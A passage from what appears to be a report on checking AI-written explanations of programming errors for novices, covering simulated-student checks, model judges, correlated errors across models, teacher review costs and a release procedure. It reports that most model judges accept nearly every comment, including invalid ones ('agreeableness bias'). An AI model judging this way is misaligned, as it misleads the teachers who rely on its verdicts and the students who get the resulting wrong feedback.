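With the check, the tool produced an answer in 76.0%, 87.5% and 73.3% of cases. The tutors answered every time, so the tool reached their precision partly by leaving out cases that they had to handle.

The percentages work out to about 18 bad hints for the 79 programs with the plain prompt. Adding the failed test and the fix to the prompt reduced the bad hints to 8 or 9 and added about ten good ones. The check then reduced the bad hints to 2 or 3, but it also removed about 11 good ones. A course should therefore improve the prompt before it adds a check.

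Using GPT-4 as the simulated student raised coverage to more than 90% but lowered precision in all three groups, to 84.8% for basic algorithms. GPT-4 often repaired the program correctly even when the explanation was wrong. This could be a problem for tools that use current models, since many of these models can probably repair a beginner's syntax error unaided. If a model succeeds in all ten tries without the explanation, the explanation passes as long as it doesn't cause the model to fail. A course would have to choose a model that fails often enough on its own for a good explanation to improve its results.

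### False explanations that lead to the right fix

The simulated student tests whether an explanation leads to a fix, not whether it is true. For instance, an explanation based on the false rule that `print` can display only text still leads a model to the right fix, `str(5)`, so it would pass both tools' checks.

An explanation can also match a wrong fix. Suppose PyFiXV had repaired the averaging function by deleting the loop, and the explanation told the student to do the same. The simulated student would delete the loop too, and all ten programs would match the fix. Running the assignment's tests would catch this mistake, so it makes sense to check the fix first.

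A model is also an unrealistic beginner because it can process an explanation full of jargon such as "string literal" without difficulty. *DebugTA* (2025) uses a simulated student, StuBot, to judge how well a tool teaches debugging, because experiments with real students are expensive and often small. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns about evaluations in which the same or a closely related model plays the student and judges the result. A tutor developed this way may suit the models' shared biases better than it suits real learners. The review recommends using different models and adding checks by people or with real students.

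### Asking a model for its opinion

A model that reads the explanation could in principle notice the false rule about `print`. In *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) tested how well models judge explanations and fixes. Eight models produced feedback on 57 faulty Python programs, and two experts rated it on six criteria, including whether the explanation was accurate and whether it mentioned problems that did not exist or did not matter.

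Several models then wrote their own descriptions of the bug and rated the same feedback. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.34, and GPT-3.5's was 0.02, barely above chance. Most of the models answered "yes" to nearly everything. They also judged their own feedback less accurately than other models' feedback, so Koutcheme and colleagues recommend using one family of models to write feedback and another to judge it.

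Giving GPT-4o a correct description of the bug raised its kappa as a judge to 0.60. The two experts' kappa with each other was 0.54 in an early round of rating, so with this help GPT-4o may have agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. A teacher can write such descriptions in advance for the usual mistakes in a fixed exercise, but not for unexpected errors.

*Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (2024), which used GPT-4 as a judge, advises against letting a model decide whether a student should see a particular message. It describes model judges as more suitable for comparing prompts or models over many outputs, where individual mistakes matter less.

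A larger test supports this caution. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models give feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then judge one another's comments. Experts had labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, which the researchers call "agreeableness bias".

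Voting helped only a little. A majority of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected removed 30.9% of the invalid comments and 4.5% of the valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest single judge, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but also 16.2% of the valid ones.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 explanations, of which 75 are bad, so precision before any check is 92.5%. The last row uses the rates at which PyFiXV's check rejected good and bad feedback on Codeforces.

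| Check | Bad explanations blocked | Good explanations blocked | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge that accepts 96% of good and rejects 25% of bad | 19 | 37 | 94.0% |
| Veto by any four of 14 judges | 23 | 42 | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 150 | 95.7% |
| A check as selective as PyFiXV's | 45 | 137 | 96.3% |

The studies used different programs and standards, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. A check blocks more good explanations for every bad one when fewer of the explanations are bad. When nearly half were bad, PyFiXV's check blocked more than three bad explanations for every good one. If only 7.5% were bad, the same check would block three good ones for every bad one. As models improve, a check may therefore block too many good explanations to be worth using, unless it also improves or is applied only to the types of error that the model still gets wrong.

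The newest judge models in that experiment were from the first half of 2025, and current models may reject more bad feedback. Some newer tools use the judge's criticisms to improve the feedback instead of only blocking it. In *REFINE* (2026), a judge model accepts or rejects each part of the feedback and explains what is wrong with any part it rejects, and the first model then revises the feedback. This could save some explanations that are good except for one sentence, but only if the judge detects the fault.

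A much simpler program can make part of the check more reliable. In *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education*, Wang (2026) used such a program to check whether the code quoted in each message appeared in the student's records and whether the message had the required parts, such as an observation and a next step. After automatic repairs, 519 of 544 messages had all the required parts. These messages could still be wrong, because a message can quote a real line and explain it incorrectly.

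Comparing quoted code with the student's program takes almost no computation and avoids a model judge's tendency to agree with the comments it checks. In Jain and colleagues' data, 91 of the 453 invalid comments referred to code that the student had not written. A text comparison might catch many of these, but only if the comment quotes the code rather than just describing it.

### Errors that both models share

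A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one model explains 10% of error messages wrongly, and another misjudges 10% of the explanations it checks. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of all explanations will be wrong and still pass the check, but that share could be close to 10% if both models misunderstand the same programs.

Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

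Recent models acting as judges also tend to be wrong on the same questions. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers to general questions, and were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which means that when one judge is wrong, a second is wrong on the same question about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 8%.

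Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Three strong models that agree therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Choosing the second model from another company may not help much. Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time, and a vote that included them did not beat the three strongest models on those questions. A weak model is useful in Phung and colleagues' tool because the tool runs tests on the model's attempted repair instead of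 relying on its judgment.

The clearest evidence for programming feedback comes from Jain and colleagues, whose 14 judges all accepted the same 26% or 29% of the invalid comments (the paper gives both figures). A vote among those judges could not have caught these comments. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that methods that look for contradictions also miss an error that models share if it is internally consistent. Catching such an error takes evidence from outside the models, such as a test result, the programming language's documentation or a teacher.

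### What a teacher's review costs

Jain and colleagues estimate that experts needed about 200 hours to label the 5,062 comments from five of the models, or about 2.4 minutes per comment. At that rate, reviewing all 64,119 explanations from *dcc --help* would have taken roughly 2,500 hours, or 250 hours a week. Students requested almost half of the explanations outside the working day, when they would have had to wait for a review.

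Teachers can review feedback faster, but they may miss more problems when they do. In *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026), ten people with teaching experience reviewed feedback for 12 minutes each. They made 178 decisions in total, with each reviewer making about one every 40 seconds. In 30% of the decisions, the reviewer did not interact with the student's program, though some may have read it without clicking on it, since it was on the same screen. A reviewer who reads only the feedback can notice a rude tone or a complete solution, but can't tell whether the explanation fits the code.

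Reviewing feedback during a class seems even harder. In *REVA* (Tang, Wong and colleagues, 2025), 20 instructors watched a replay of a class with 111 students and sent help as if it were live, with six minutes for some of the tasks. With a basic tool, 44% of a sample of the generated messages were incorrect, as were 45% of a sample of the messages instructors sent, so their review removed almost none of the errors.

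Other instructors used a tool with a structured template that highlighted the parts of the code each message referred to. In their samples, 14% of the generated messages and 9% of those they sent were incorrect. As with GPT-4's hints, most of the improvement came from generating better messages in the first place.

Software can also reduce repeated work. REVA lets an instructor review similar errors together and applies a correction to other messages with the same problem. In a second study, 12 instructors reviewed feedback with and without these features and produced significantly better feedback with them.

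ValiAssist turns an instructor's edit into a rule that the instructor can inspect and change. A rule has a condition and an action, such as adding an invitation to office hours when the code has severe problems and the message doesn't mention them. In a trial with 16 instructors, feedback produced with ValiAssist met 91% of the instructors' own criteria, compared with 57% when they wrote rules in ordinary language.

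An explanation can meet an instructor's criteria and still be wrong. Of the 83 rules participants wrote in an earlier study for the same project, 28 made messages shorter, 20 removed direct solutions, and only 3 concerned how the message explained the error. Such rules help enforce a course's policies, but they can't replace checking whether a diagnosis is true. A mistaken rule also affects every message it matches.

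### Approving explanations in advance

Many students make the same mistakes, so a teacher can write or approve one explanation and use it hundreds of times. Denny and colleagues' tool for Java covered 92% of failed submissions with 53 types of error. Even if each explanation took an hour to write and test, the whole set would take 53 hours, about 2% of the time needed to review every explanation in the *dcc --help* courses.

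Explanations written by experts need not be worse than a model's, since Santos and Becker's students were often faster with experts' messages than with GPT-4's. But an explanation that covers a whole class of errors has to be more general than those messages were.

The main risk is attaching a correct explanation to the wrong error. When a message has several possible causes, as Java's "cannot find symbol" does, a rule must also match a pattern in the code, such as a name that differs by one letter from a declared variable. If no pattern matches, the tool should treat the error as a new one.

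A teacher-approved explanation works better for Python's message about an invalid "unicodeescape", because nearly every case has the same cause. A language model could draft the explanation, but a teacher should test it on several real student programs before approving it.

### Auditing a sample

Most courses don't have the staff time to check every new explanation, but they can check a sample. Checking 300 explanations at 2.4 minutes each takes about 12 hours. The sample can show which types of error the tool handles badly, so that staff can raise the threshold or switch off explanations for those types, but checking it can't help students who have already read a wrong explanation.

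The audit should include explanations that the check blocked. If staff review only the explanations students saw, they can measure precision but can't tell how many good explanations the tool is withholding. They also need separate samples for compile-time and run-time errors, because a tool that does well on frequent errors can have a good average and still fail on rarer ones.

An audit can also reveal large differences between kinds of help. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, 92.5% of the written hints were helpful, but only 66% of the generated test cases were valid. A course with those results could keep the hints and show students only the test cases that a correct solution passes.

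Student reports are a poor substitute for these checks, since learners in the statistics experiment reported few of the planted errors. Reports can give staff more cases to examine, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that the explanations are right.

Staff may want a model judge to extend the audit to every message. The share that the judge accepts, *A*, depends on the share of messages that are good, *g*, the share of good ones it accepts, *a*, and the share of bad ones it rejects, *r*:

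*A* = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *r*)

If *a* is 0.96 and *r* is 0.25, the estimated share of good messages is 95% when the judge accepts 95% of all messages, but only 90% when it accepts 94%. Because a one-point change in the acceptance rate changes the estimate by almost five points, small errors in *a* and *r* can make the result useless.

Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by combining 14 judges with human labels. Their estimate of a model's precision was off by as much as 15.8 percentage points with no labelled data, but the largest error averaged 1.2 points when they used labelled comments from five other models. This helps course staff compare models, but it doesn't identify which messages are wrong.

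### A release procedure

A course could combine these methods in the following order. No published study has tested the whole sequence, so staff should try it on old submissions before students use it.

1. Run the student's original program and confirm that it produces the reported error. If it doesn't, show the original message and suggest checking files, libraries and other settings.
2. Look for an explanation that a teacher has already approved for this message and this pattern in the code. If there is one, show it below the original message.
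3. Otherwise, generate several fixes. Remove those that don't compile or parse, run the tests if the program is complete enough, and keep the closest remaining fix.
4. Ask the model to write an explanation from the student's program, the message and that fix.
5. Compare every line number and piece of quoted code with the student's program, and check that the explanation follows the course's rules on giving away solutions.
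6. Have a weaker model try to repair the program with and without the explanation. Accept the explanation only if it helps often enough, using a threshold that staff have set on rated examples from the course.
7. If the explanation passes, show it below the original message with a label that a model wrote it.
8. If it fails any check, start again from step 3, up to a fixed limit. After that, show the original message alone and offer a way to ask a teacher.
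9. Record the shown and blocked explanations, audit a sample of both, and repeat the audit whenever the model or prompt changes.

For the averaging function, step 3 keeps only the added colon. If the explanation is "Your indentation is wrong", step 6 should block it, because a model that follows this explanation is less likely to repair the program. If the model adds the colon anyway, the false explanation could still reach the student, and probably only an audit would find it.

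A model judge could check explanations of run-time errors after step 6, since models have made mistakes more often on these errors. The judge should come from a different model family than the model that wrote the explanation. Before using it, staff should measure how many good explanations it blocks, because the usual judge in Jain and colleagues' study would block about two good explanations for each bad one.

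One round of the procedure takes 31 outputs instead of one: ten fixes, one explanation and twenty attempted repairs. At the average price of a *dcc --help* explanation, this would have raised that tool's ten-week bill from 104 US dollars to about 3,200, not counting repeated rounds or savings from approved explanations. The tool can generate the ten fixes at the same time, and later the twenty repairs, but the student still waits for three stages instead of one, so the original message should appear at once, while the checks run.

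When an explanation is blocked, the student still has the compiler's message but may be stuck. When Phung and colleagues placed Python 3.12's own message beside a fix, only 35.0% of the combinations met their four-part standard. This is why the link to a teacher in step 8 matters. Phung and colleagues also suggest that a human tutor take over when every automatic attempt fails. The teacher could see the blocked explanation along with the student's code, since parts of the explanation may be right. If the same error keeps reaching staff, they can write an explanation and add it to the approved set, so later students receive it at step 2.
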